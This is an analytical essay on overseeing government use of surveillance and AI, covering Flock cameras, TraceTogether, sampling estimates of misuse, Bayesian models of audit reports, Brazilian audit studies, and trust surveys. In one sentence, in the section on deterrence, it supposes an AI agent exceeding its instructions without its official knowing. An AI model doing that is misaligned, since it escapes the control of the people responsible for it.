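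By February 2026, at least 30 localities had switched off their Flock license plate cameras or cancelled their contracts since the start of 2025. Flagstaff, Arizona, first tightened its rules. Its police left the national and statewide networks, shared data with only two local agencies and cut storage from 30 days to 14. The council still ended the contract, and the mayor said the community had lost trust in Flock. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to stop using the cameras, as part of a yearly review of surveillance technology (KPBS, *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026). In December, Columbus, Ohio, decided not to renew its contract after investigations into two of its officers for improper access (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026). The mayor still thinks the technology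 is valuable but wants an independent audit before the city considers it again.

These decisions show that a system can lose its political support when misuse is disclosed, but they are a poor measure of how the public as a whole reacted. Flock says it gains many more agencies than it loses, and some cities debated the issue and kept their cameras. Many objectors were also responding to the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. A Santa Cruz councillor said one turning point for her was an ICE agent's killing of a woman in Minneapolis, which had nothing to do with the cameras.

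Flock has since added filters that block certain search terms where state law forbids such searches, and it now requires officers to choose a type of offence from a menu. The same councillor worried that an officer doing an immigration search would pick a more "palatable" option. If so, the logs would show less misuse even though just as much was occurring. Officers who know that outsiders read the logs have a reason to word their entries carefully.

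### Singapore's TraceTogether

TraceTogether was a Covid-19 contact-tracing system, not an AI system, but it is an unusually clear example of a lawful use that broke a public assurance. A phone app or small token recorded which other users had been nearby. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, wrote in reply to a Facebook comment that only authorised contact tracers would use the data (Mothership, 2021).

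On 4 January 2021 another minister told Parliament that police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. They had always had this power, under a section of the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) that covers any data, and had already requested the data in a murder case. The next day Balakrishnan said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). The police request would have complied with a contract allowing any lawful use.

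The government acknowledged its error within days and promised a law. According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, the new law limited use of the data to contact tracing and seven categories of serious offence, and officials who misused the data faced fines or up to two years in prison. In September, the home affairs minister stated in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (Shanmugam, 2021) that police had not accessed the data for investigations from February to August. He was reporting on his own police force, but he at least gave a specific figure that could be compared with a published limit. The government shut the system down in 2024 and deleted the data, except for records from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024)).

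*TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that only 1,155 users had asked to deregister from the programme by the end of April 2021, and that about 92% of the population over the age of six had joined. Participation had been 78% in early January. Anyone who measured trust by enrolment would conclude that the disclosure had done no harm.

Enrolment is a bad measure because the government had announced in October 2020 that people would need TraceTogether to check in at public venues. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers scored the words people used about their concerns as positive or negative, and the average was lowest in January 2021, even as uptake grew. Scoring words is crude, and the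 researchers spoke to different people each month, so the dip is only suggestive. *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 users in 2022. One had felt betrayed by the government, while another thought that only criminals needed to worry.

### Estimating a misuse rate

Both cases became known through particular disclosures, which don't show how common misuse is. Overseers can estimate the rate of misuse by drawing records at random and checking each one. If they check 3,000 records and find no misuse, the true rate might be zero, or misuse might be rare enough that the sample missed it.

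If the true rate of misuse is *p*, the probability that *n* randomly drawn records contain no misuse is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%. For 3,000 records the limit is about 0.1%, and for any large sample it is close to 3/*n*. If the true rate were above 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 records would contain no misuse less than 5% of the time. The limit is the highest rate that the sample fails to rule out, so the true rate may be well below it.

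In a system with 10 million uses, an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of misuse still leaves room for 10,000 cases. If there were 5,000 cases, a sample of 3,000 uses would include none of them about 22% of the time. To bring the limit down to 100 cases, the overseers would have to check about 300,000 records. Sampling also catches very few offenders. A sample of 3,000 covers only 0.03% of the records, so almost all misuse will go unexamined even if the estimate of its rate is good.

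The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they recognise only half the cases, they flag records at a rate of *p*/2, so the upper limit doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 cases. If they recognise one case in ten, the limit rises to 1%, or 100,000. Overseers can estimate the share of misuse that reviewers recognise by planting known examples among the records and counting how many the reviewers flag.

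Reviewers can also raise false alarms. The Californian town of Tiburon searched its Flock logs for the names of federal agencies and flagged 22 police forces that seemed to have run searches on those agencies' behalf. A local newspaper checked the logs the town gave it and could not confirm this for five of them, according to Local News Matters.

A random sample also has to come from a complete list of uses, because misuse that nobody logged cannot be selected. Some searches under Section 702, an American surveillance programme, went uncounted.

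### What counts as one use

Whoever defines a "use" sets the denominator of a misuse rate. Buford's officers ran some of their searches across more than 5,800 camera networks at once. Each of those searches was one use to the officer, but could count as more than 5,800 if every network treats a search of its own cameras as a use. In Palo Alto, California, out-of-state and federal agencies ran nationwide searches that included the city's cameras, but the police told The Almanac that no local records had matched. Those agencies used Palo Alto's data if a search counts as a use, but not if a use requires the delivery of a record.

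Whether an auditor samples prompts or people can matter as much as the size of the sample. Suppose an agency's analysts send 10 million prompts to an AI system while investigating 2,000 people, 100 of whom should never have been targets. The analysts sent 20 prompts about each of those 100 people, or 2,000 in all. The misuse rate is 0.02% of prompts but 5% of people. An auditor who checks 3,000 random prompts has about a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong. An auditor who checks the files of 100 random people has less than a 1% chance of missing the misuse, if the files show who was a proper target.

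## When does better oversight give the public better reasons to trust?

Better sampling can help an overseer find misuse, but OpenAI's pledge, like most proposals for better oversight, rests on a longer argument with four premises:

1. The reform raises the detection rate, which is the share of existing misuse that an overseer finds.
2. Detection deters or corrects misuse.
3. The findings reach the public undistorted.
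4. The public can tell a strong overseer from a weak one.

If all four conditions hold, there is less misuse and the public gets better evidence. Deterrence reduces misuse by changing how officials behave. Detection, publication and the public's knowledge of the overseer determine how much reason a favourable report gives the public to trust.

### A worked example

Suppose a government runs 1,000 AI programmes, and everyone knows that 300 of them involve serious misuse but not which ones. A citizen who knows nothing else about a particular programme should be 70% confident that officials use it properly. An overseer then issues a report on each programme, which is clean if the overseer found no serious misuse and adverse if it did. The overseer wrongly issues an adverse report on 2% of the properly run programmes.

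A weak overseer with a detection rate of 20% finds 60 of the 300 misused programmes and wrongly accuses 14 of the 700 proper ones. It issues 926 clean reports, 686 of them on properly run programmes, so a clean report raises confidence that a programme is properly run from 70% to 74%. A strong overseer with a detection rate of 80% finds 240 of the 300 misused programmes. It issues 746 clean reports, 686 of them again on properly run programmes, so a clean report raises confidence from 70% to 92%.

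The likelihood ratio measures how strong a reason for trust each clean report gives. It is the probability of a clean report if the programme is properly run, divided by the probability of one if it is misused. This is 98% divided by 80%, or about 1.2, for the weak overseer, and 98% divided by 20%, or 4.9, for the strong one. Multiplying the odds of proper use before the report (70 to 30) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

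The strong overseer's clean reports are much better evidence, but it issues fewer of them. The chance that a programme gets an adverse report rises from 7.4% to 25.4%. The table adds a case in which officials withhold half of the adverse findings and another in which the strong overseer deters half of the misuse.

| | Weak overseer | Strong overseer | Strong overseer, half of adverse findings withheld | Strong overseer, misuse halved |
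|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the report | 70% | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Chance of an adverse report | 7.4% | 25.4% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Confidence after a clean report | 74% | 92% | 79% | 97% |
| Confidence after an adverse report | 19% | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Average confidence after the report | 70% | 70% | 70% | 85% |

### Why better detection alone doesn't raise average trust

In the first three columns, average confidence after the report is the same as confidence before it. This holds for any detection rate, as long as the public knows the rates and updates consistently, meaning by the rules of probability. Let *q* be confidence before the report, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The probability of a clean report is

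*C* = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*),

and the probability of an adverse report is *A* = 1 − *C*. Confidence is *q*(1 − *f*)/*C* after a clean report and *qf*/*A* after an adverse one. To get the average, multiply each by the chance of that report and add:

*C* × *q*(1 − *f*)/*C* + *A* × *qf*/*A* = *q*(1 − *f*) + *qf* = *q*.

The detection rate has dropped out because a better overseer makes each clean report more reassuring but also produces more adverse reports, and the two effects cancel exactly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, describe this as a fundamental property of consistent updating: people cannot expect new information to shift their own beliefs in a particular direction. If they expected such a shift, they should already have made it.

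So for a public like this, better detection can raise average trust only by reducing misuse. If the stronger overseer deters half of the misuse, average confidence rises to 85%.

The result is about an average over many programmes, so it is easy to miss when looking at just one. A programme checked by the strong overseer gets a clean report about three times in four, and confidence in it then rises by 22 points. Someone who surveyed the public after one of those reports might conclude that better oversight had raised trust, because they would have missed the programmes in which confidence fell sharply.

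Adverse reports can also be a misleading sign of failure. Even after misuse has halved, 13.7% of programmes get one, almost twice as many as under the weak overseer. Misuse would have to fall from 30% to about 7% for adverse reports to be as rare as before the reform.

### Does the reform raise the detection rate?

Detecting misuse depends on several steps. If agencies keep adequate records in half of the misused programmes, the overseer has enough staff to review half of those, and reviewers recognise the misuse in 80% of the programmes they review, the detection rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. Software that let the same staff review every programme with adequate records would double the rate to 40%. Reaching 80% would require agencies to keep better records too.

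A tool that flags more records may also flag more innocent ones. If the strong overseer's false alarm rate rose from 2% to 10%, confidence after a clean report would fall only from 92% to 91%. But confidence after an adverse report would rise from 6% to 23%, so an agency that really had misused its system could more plausibly claim that the software had flagged it wrongly.

Agencies that can choose whether to be reviewed may avoid a better reviewer. Kartik and colleagues model a seller who privately knows something about the quality of a product and decides whether to pay for a public test. The more informative the test is, the fewer sellers take it. Buyers think well of any seller who volunteers, because mostly good ones do. The worst volunteers benefit from this, but a more accurate test is more likely to expose them, so they stop volunteering. The same reasoning suggests that if a voluntary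 scheme for reviewing government AI improves its tools, it could lose the agencies that most need review.

### Does detection reduce misuse?

The best evidence on deterrence comes from local government spending in Brazil, not from AI. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The auditors examined accounts, inspected construction projects and checked whether public services existed. Their reports went to prosecutors and the local legislature, and the government published the findings online.

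By 2015 the lottery had picked some municipalities more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with first-time ones picked in the same lotteries between 2006 and 2013. Because chance decided which municipalities had an earlier audit, differences between the two groups can be attributed to that audit.

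Municipalities with an earlier audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption, such as fraud in awarding contracts. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better, which would also have lowered the auditors' count. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, about 20% more likely. In the researchers' model of mayors' behaviour, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections for much less. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that detection deters corruption mainly when it leads to punishment.

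The Brazilian audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored medical supplies. This is a bad sign for AI oversight, because some misuse of AI is careless and some comes from the system itself. Audits can't deter an official from letting an AI agent exceed its instructions if the official doesn't know it is happening. Someone has to correct such faults, and the audits don't seem to have corrected much carelessness.

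If the strong overseer cut misuse by the same 7.9%, the rate would fall from 30% to 27.6%, and average confidence would rise only from 70% to about 72%. The comparison is crude because the study counted corrupt acts and the example counts misused programmes. It may also understate what audits can do. Every municipality in the study could expect that the lottery might pick it, so the 7.9% is the added effect of having already been audited and leaves out any deterrence from the lottery itself.

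Other studies that Avis and colleagues review found larger effects from raising the risk of an audit. In a Brazilian experiment, telling municipalities that their risk of an audit was about 20 percentage points higher reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Indonesian villages, 24% of the reported spending on an infrastructure project was missing, and making an audit certain cut this by 8 percentage points, or a third. Even that is less than the halving in the worked example. Deterrence may also wear off. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect disappeared by later rounds of audits. In Brazil, by contrast, mayors could not predict when their municipalities would be audited.

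### Do findings reach the public undistorted?

The strong overseer is far less useful to the public if officials withhold its adverse findings and the public can't tell. Suppose half of the adverse findings go into a classified annex while the public version states that the overseer found no serious misuse. Confidence after a clean report then falls from 92% to 79%, because the public in effect has an overseer with a detection rate of 40%. If officials withhold three-quarters of the adverse findings, confidence falls to 74%, the same as after a clean report from the weak overseer that publishes everything.

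This calculation assumes that the public cannot tell a withheld finding from a clean report. If the overseer had to publish a verdict on every programme by a fixed date, the public could notice a missing verdict and treat it as a bad sign.

Brazil also provides evidence about what happens when findings do become public. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors were eligible for re-election in October 2004. Under the lottery, auditors went to 205 of them before the election and to the other 168 afterwards. Only voters in the first group could learn the findings before they voted.

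On average, an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the effect depended heavily on what the audit found. Among mayors audited before the election, voters re-elected about 53% of those with no corrupt violations and about 20% of those with three. Among mayors audited afterwards, the rate stayed near 40% at almost every level of corruption. Voters seem to have expected about one violation and punished mayors who had more.

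This resembles the worked example, in which reports move confidence in both directions and the changes cancel out, but it doesn't confirm that example, because re-election is not the same as trust and the estimate is imprecise. The data are also compatible with a 14-point fall in the average chance of re-election. The estimates of how much voters punished corruption are somewhat fragile too. In the researchers' preferred analysis, two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points and three by almost 14, but that analysis leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. When they are included, the effect of each additional violation is about half as large and is not statistically significant.

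Local radio, the main source of local political news in smaller Brazilian towns, made the reactions stronger. Where a municipality had one radio station, a report of two violations reduced the chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a report of no corruption in a municipality with local radio raised it by 17 percentage points. Radio may also have helped to deter corruption. Avis and colleagues found that in municipalities with an AM station, each audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%. They found no such effect in municipalities without local media. The lottery did not determine which towns had radio, so some other difference between the towns might explain these results, although both research teams checked several possibilities, such as income and urbanisation.

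Later trials are a reason for caution about how readily voters respond. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled six experiments in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with 24,007 observations. Researchers told randomly chosen voters how their politicians had performed. In most of the trials, they first asked voters what they expected. Better-than-expected news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points and worse-than-expected news raised it by 0.4, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The trials were large enough that they would probably have detected a change in the votes of 5 people in 100.

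These trials delivered the information privately, by flyer, text message or video. In Brazil in 2004, radio stations could broadcast the audit findings, and rival candidates used them in their campaigns. That may explain some of the difference, because a voter who hears a finding on the radio knows that others have heard it too, and a rival who repeats it can explain why it matters. Making an overseer's findings available may therefore do little unless others publicize or use them.

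### How people react to exposed wrongdoing

A stronger overseer will usually publish more bad news, so it matters whether people direct their distrust at the right target. In a field experiment before Mexico's 2009 municipal elections, some of the distrust spread to politicians the bad news was not about. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment, which covered 2,360 voting precincts in 12 municipalities. In 150 randomly chosen precincts, households got a flyer showing what share of a federal infrastructure fund the mayor had spent corruptly, according to federal auditors. Households in another 300 precincts got similar flyers about ordinary spending, and those in the remaining 1,910 got nothing. Comparing the corruption flyer with the ordinary ones separates the effect of its content from the effect of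 getting any flyer.

The corruption flyer reduced turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52%. The incumbent party lost votes equal to 0.4% of registered voters, but its challengers lost 0.9%. The challengers lost more where their candidate was a member of the local congress, a group voters already held in low regard. Chong and colleagues suggest that people took the corruption as a sign of what politicians were generally like, and so saw less reason to vote for any of them.

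The researchers also surveyed 750 people about ten days after the election. On average, the flyer did not change the share who thought their municipal government was dishonest, which was already 45% among those who got an ordinary flyer. But where auditors had found more than two-thirds of the money misspent, that share rose by 36 points and turnout fell by 7. People apparently changed their minds only when the news was worse than they expected, as they would if they updated their beliefs consistently.

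Only two of the 12 municipalities had corruption above two-thirds, so the results for severe cases could reflect something particular to those places. The turnout results are also hard to explain if people were simply reacting to how bad the news was, because turnout fell by 1.8 points where the flyer revealed little corruption but hardly at all where it revealed a moderate amount.

If people react to AI oversight in the same way, an adverse report on one agency could lower trust in others that use similar systems properly. This can be reasonable, because agencies may share suppliers, rules and managers, so misuse in one is some evidence about the rest. It is a mistake when people ignore differences between agencies that they could know about, such as a clean report from a strong overseer.

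### Can the public tell a strong overseer from a weak one?

Average trust stays at 70% when the public knows the detection rate. The next table shows what happens when the public doesn't know it. Misuse stays at 30% throughout, so the agencies' conduct deserves 70% confidence.

| | Public believes the overseer finds 20% | Public believes the overseer finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer really finds 20%** | 70% | 86% |
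| **Overseer really finds 80%** | 60% | 70% |

When people overrate a weak overseer, average confidence rises to 86% although nobody's conduct has improved. The overseer misses most misuse, so it issues many clean reports, and the public treats each one as strong evidence. When people underrate a strong overseer, average confidence drops to 60%, because they hear more adverse reports and are hardly reassured by the clean ones.

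This gives a government that wants trust an incentive to improve how oversight looks rather than how well it works. Making a weak overseer look strong raises trust by 16 points, while strengthening it without telling anyone lowers trust by 10 points. A rise in trust is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has measured the detection rate and the public roughly knows the result.

People may also doubt an overseer's claims about its own abilities. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a person who thinks a source of information may not work as stated. The person gives weight *τ* to the source's stated accuracy and the remaining weight to some alternative, then updates consistently on the mixture. Someone who seems to underreact to evidence may be reasoning well about a source they don't fully trust.

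For example, a citizen might think the strong overseer is equally likely to work as stated or to be a rubber stamp that issues only clean reports. A clean report then raises the citizen's confidence in the programme to 79%, the same as if officials had withheld half of the adverse findings. It also lowers the citizen's estimate of the chance that the overseer works as stated from 50% to 43%, because a rubber stamp is more likely to issue a clean report. An adverse report would show that the overseer works as stated, since a rubber stamp would never issue one. An honest overseer may therefore have to publish some adverse reports before citizens give its clean reports much weight.

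A supporter of the agency might instead read the same reports with even odds that the overseer is hostile and always issues adverse ones. An adverse report would then leave the supporter 57% confident in the programme, compared with 6% for someone who trusted the overseer completely. Both citizens update consistently, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is irrational. Noor and Yang give a similar everyday example, in which a request for money from a work acquaintance is so unusual that it may mainly lead the recipient to suspect a scam.

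### Does the public update consistently?

One could object that the result on average trust applies only to people who multiply odds by likelihood ratios, which real people do not do. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake people make.

People misjudge how strong evidence is, but this makes little difference in the worked example. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two equally likely decks of cards. Participants saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated which deck it was. They overreacted to weak evidence (a likelihood ratio below about 1.8) and underreacted to stronger evidence. On average, they treated evidence of strength *S* as if its strength were 0.88 × *S*^0.76, where *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

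Under that formula, a clean report from the weak overseer would raise confidence to 75% instead of 74%, and one from the strong overseer would raise it to 89% instead of 92%. People would also underreact to adverse reports. Average confidence would be 72% with the weak overseer and 71% with the strong one, so better detection still wouldn't raise it. The experiment used even starting odds, so this applies the formula outside the conditions tested, but the errors would have to be much larger to overturn the result.

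We may learn more from the experiment about which kinds of oversight people will pay for. Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing, and the participants bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. A legislature with similar preferences might fund several superficial reviews when it would learn more from one thorough audit.

A more serious problem is that people may start out wrong about how common misuse is. If misuse affects 10% of programmes but the public believes it affects 30%, reports will be better than people expect. Average confidence will rise from 70% to 72% with the weak overseer and to 83% with the strong one, closer to the 90% that the agencies deserve. If the public believes 30% but the true figure is 50%, average confidence will fall to 68% with the weak overseer and 57% with the strong one. Better detection alone can therefore raise average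 trust, but only where the public was too pessimistic.

Kartik and colleagues prove a general version of this. When two people disagree, each should expect more informative evidence to move the other's belief closer to their own, on average. An honest agency that thinks the public misjudges it therefore has a reason to welcome a strong overseer. But an agency that is wrong about its own conduct would welcome one too, so welcoming oversight is only weak evidence that an agency is honest.

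Public beliefs about performance can be very inaccurate. Across the trials that Dunning and colleagues pooled, the correlation between what voters believed about their politicians' performance and the information they were later given was only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Voters can at least partly observe the matters those trials covered, such as public services and municipal budgets, so there is little reason to expect their beliefs about classified AI to be more accurate.

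Uneven attention could do even more damage. Suppose people hear about every adverse report but never about clean ones, and don't treat the silence as good news. Average confidence would then be 66% with the weak overseer and 54% with the strong one, although misuse was 30% in both cases. To correct for this, people would need to know that the overseer had looked and that they would have heard about an adverse report.

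## What surveys of trust measure

Governments usually measure public trust by commissioning surveys, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. Researchers have not settled on a common vocabulary for people's views of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and noted that writers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the terms mean different things. The word "trust" and its variants appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, but only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust.

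### Four kinds of question

The oldest American survey question on trust is about government in general. Since 1958 pollsters have asked people how often they trust the federal government to do the right thing. The share answering "almost always" or "most of the time" was 73% that year, 77% in 1964 and 53% in 1972, according to Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation. The record is useful for tracking the national mood. But people may be thinking of the economy, a war or the president when they answer, so it is poor evidence of trust in any one agency's use of AI.

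Other questions name an agency. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), 1,063 adult citizens rated federal agencies in February 2026. Customs and Border Protection and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had almost the same net score (positive ratings minus negative ones), at −4 and −5 points. But 25% of people gave the border agency the lowest rating, compared with 15% for the IRS, and more people were neutral about the IRS. An agency with many firm opponents can therefore have the same net score as one that people don't feel strongly about.

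Pollsters can also ask about a single use of AI. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) concerns a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about its services. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that 59% of people were concerned about the use of AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, up from 44% in 2022/23. Questions like these are the most useful for judging a particular programme, because respondents have roughly the same thing in mind. The answers can still be ambiguous. Someone might distrust a government chatbot because chatbots make mistakes or because officials might keep a record of their questions, and better oversight would do more to address the second worry.

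Trust, as defined here, is a willingness to rely on an institution, so the survey questions that come closest to measuring it ask what people would do, such as whether they would share their data, pay a charge, comply with an order or opt out of a scheme. What people do is better evidence than what they say they would do, but only if they knew they had a choice. A patient who has never heard of the right to opt out of some uses of their health records doesn't show trust by staying in, so Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) covers whether people understand that right. Enrolment in Singapore's TraceTogether was also a misleading sign of trust, because people needed it to enter public venues. The public usually has no choice about a secret programme, so researchers have no behaviour to measure.

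### The UK tracker survey

The British government has surveyed the public about their trust in its handling of data since 2021. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports the fourth wave, in which 4,947 people answered online in July and August 2024. Of these, 85% trusted the National Health Service to act in their best interest, 67% trusted regulators, 38% trusted the government and 33% trusted social media companies.

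More people trusted the government when the question was narrower. About 48% trusted it to keep their data safe, and 41% trusted it to be open about what it did with the data. These answers are compatible with the 38%, because a person can doubt that ministers have her interests at heart and still think that government computers are secure. But a department that wanted to report more trust could get a figure ten points higher by choosing the question about data safety.

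DSIT also interviewed a small group of people by telephone because they rarely use the internet. Only 22% of them trusted the government. An online survey leaves out most of these people, although many may depend on public services that use AI.

The same survey included a choice experiment, which resembles a real decision more closely than a rating does. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary data-sharing schemes and picked the one they preferred. The schemes differed in who shared the data, who received it, what it was for and what safeguard applied. The organisations sharing and receiving the data together accounted for about 72% of people's choices, the safeguard for 15% and the purpose for 12%.

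These results do not show that safeguards hardly matter. The organisations ranged from the NHS to big technology companies, so their reputations differed widely. The safeguards that DSIT describes, such as time limits on access and public control over some uses, do not include inspection by an outside body. Respondents also could not refuse to share their data, so the results show which scheme they preferred but not whether they would have accepted either.

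A newer official survey, DSIT (2026), shows how much people's comfort with data use can depend on the stated purpose. It covered 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. 72% were comfortable with the government using data to uncover patterns and trends, and 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so. When the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services, the figure was 77% for both. This was the survey's first year, so it cannot yet show a trend.

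### The OECD Trust Survey

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has collected the most detailed international evidence on what people expect of government AI. In its 2025 survey, it asked people to think about how agencies "could use AI in the future" and to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that the agencies would achieve six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts 6 to 10 as confident, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as not confident.

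| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information from unauthorised access or misuse | 32% |

These averages count every country equally, so Iceland has as much weight as Britain. People were more confident that AI would make government efficient than that government would use it properly. They split almost evenly on human oversight, with 37% confident and 36% not confident. About a quarter of answers were neutral or "do not know".

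The OECD also counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about. It found that 35% were confident about none, 25% about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six.

The OECD calls the 35% "very skeptical", which is too strong. The group includes anyone who answered 5 to every item, or "do not know" to every item, along with those who answered 0 throughout. The cut-off also hides some changes in trust. If a reform moved many people from 1 to 5, the share who were confident would not change, while a much smaller shift from 5 to 6 would raise it.

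None of the six outcomes concerns overseers in the sense used here. "Human oversight" in this survey means that a person makes the critical decisions, and an agency could meet that condition without any inspector general or court checking its work. The question is about future use, so the answers do not evaluate any existing system. The OECD also did not ask about secret programmes. Its introduction to the question gave Alexa and Siri as familiar examples of AI, and people who had those in mind were probably not thinking about software that selects surveillance targets.

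A separate question is more relevant to whether officials use systems as intended. On average, 52% of people thought it likely that a public agency would use personal data they had shared for legitimate purposes only. The OECD notes that this is 20 percentage points higher than the 32% who were confident that agencies would protect personal information when using AI. AI may account for some of the gap, but the questions differ in other ways. The AI question also covers unauthorised access, including theft by hackers, and people may more readily call something "likely" than say they are "confident" of it.

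### What goes with confidence in government AI

The OECD used a regression to find out which views are associated with confidence in government AI. A regression estimates how one thing varies with each of several others while holding the rest constant. This one predicts how many of six outcomes a person is confident about. The predictors include trust in the national government and civil service, and views on many aspects of government. The OECD adjusted for age, education, knowledge of AI and country.

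Confidence that government would regulate new technologies appropriately was the strongest predictor among views about government. People who thought this likely were confident about 0.75 more outcomes than otherwise similar people. This is a large difference, because the shares in the table add up to an average of 2.2 outcomes per person. People who thought that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes were confident about 0.25 more. Knowledge of AI mattered about as much as views on regulation. People who felt able to explain AI were confident about 0.74 more outcomes than people who did not know what it was.

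The OECD describes regulation as the variable with the greatest effect on attitudes, but the predictor in the regression is people's opinion of regulation, which a good law that nobody has heard of would not change. The regression therefore does not show that regulating AI well makes people trust government AI. The survey questions on regulation and on government AI also overlap, because the one on regulation gives AI as its example of a new technology. And influence could run the other way, if people who have had good experiences with AI in public services conclude that it must be well regulated.

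A favourable view of government in general could also produce both answers. The OECD's adjustment for trust in the national government should remove part of this influence, but a single survey answer measures a person's general outlook only roughly. Some of the influence seems to remain, because people who expected their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more AI outcomes, although cutting emissions does not make an algorithm fairer. The OECD's explanation is that climate change and AI are both hard to govern, so people who think their government can handle one expect it to handle the other. That is plausible, but it means that the answers partly measure people's view of government's overall competence rather than of its AI.

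### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have probably never thought about government AI before a pollster asks them about it. In the OECD countries, 8% said they were not familiar with AI and 50% had only a general idea of what it means. In the UK tracker, 44% of people remembered a recent news story about the use of data, but roughly half of those people could not say what it was about. The OECD warns against reading its results as "fully informed, stable attitudes".

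People without a settled opinion will usually still answer a survey question, and their answer may depend on the previous question or that morning's news. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people again a few weeks later. If many change sides although nothing relevant has happened, a small change between two surveys means little. Offering a "not sure" option also helps, because it lets people avoid inventing an opinion.

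### Party and incumbent

The newest large American survey on this subject measures confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, not trust in its own use of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026), show that 5% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence and another 20% had "some", so the share of Americans who are confident is either 5% or 25%, depending on whether "some" counts.

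The total changed little, but Republicans and Democrats made large shifts in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during that period.

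Trust in information from federal agencies changed in the same way, according to AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. The share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

Some of this may be a response to real events. A Democrat who learned that the president had fired most of the Cabinet departments' inspectors general had a reason to become less confident. But Republicans became more confident over the same period. Changes in the agencies' conduct could explain both shifts only if the two groups wanted different things from the agencies or heard about different actions. Anyone evaluating a 2025 reform could have found that confidence rose or fell, depending on which party's supporters they looked at.

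Britain's tracker may have a similar problem. Trust in the government rose from 31% in August 2023 to 38% in the summer of 2024, and trust in its handling of data rose by four to six points on all five measures. Labour had defeated the Conservatives on 4 July 2024, 11 days before the online survey began. New ministers could hardly have changed how departments handle data in that time, so the change of government is a more likely explanation than better data protection, though the survey cannot rule out other causes.

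### General mood

People's answers to specific questions can also reflect how they feel about government as a whole, and the OECD's figures suggest that this happens often. If people's answers about the six outcomes were unrelated, about 6% would be confident about none of them and about 3% would be confident about five or six. The actual shares are 35% and 22%.

Some of this clustering is reasonable, because a person who thinks officials are incompetent should expect them to fail at several things. Some of it reflects differences between countries. Some may come from people who give every item the same score to finish sooner. The six items are therefore not six independent measurements, and confidence in human oversight might rise for reasons that have little to do with it.

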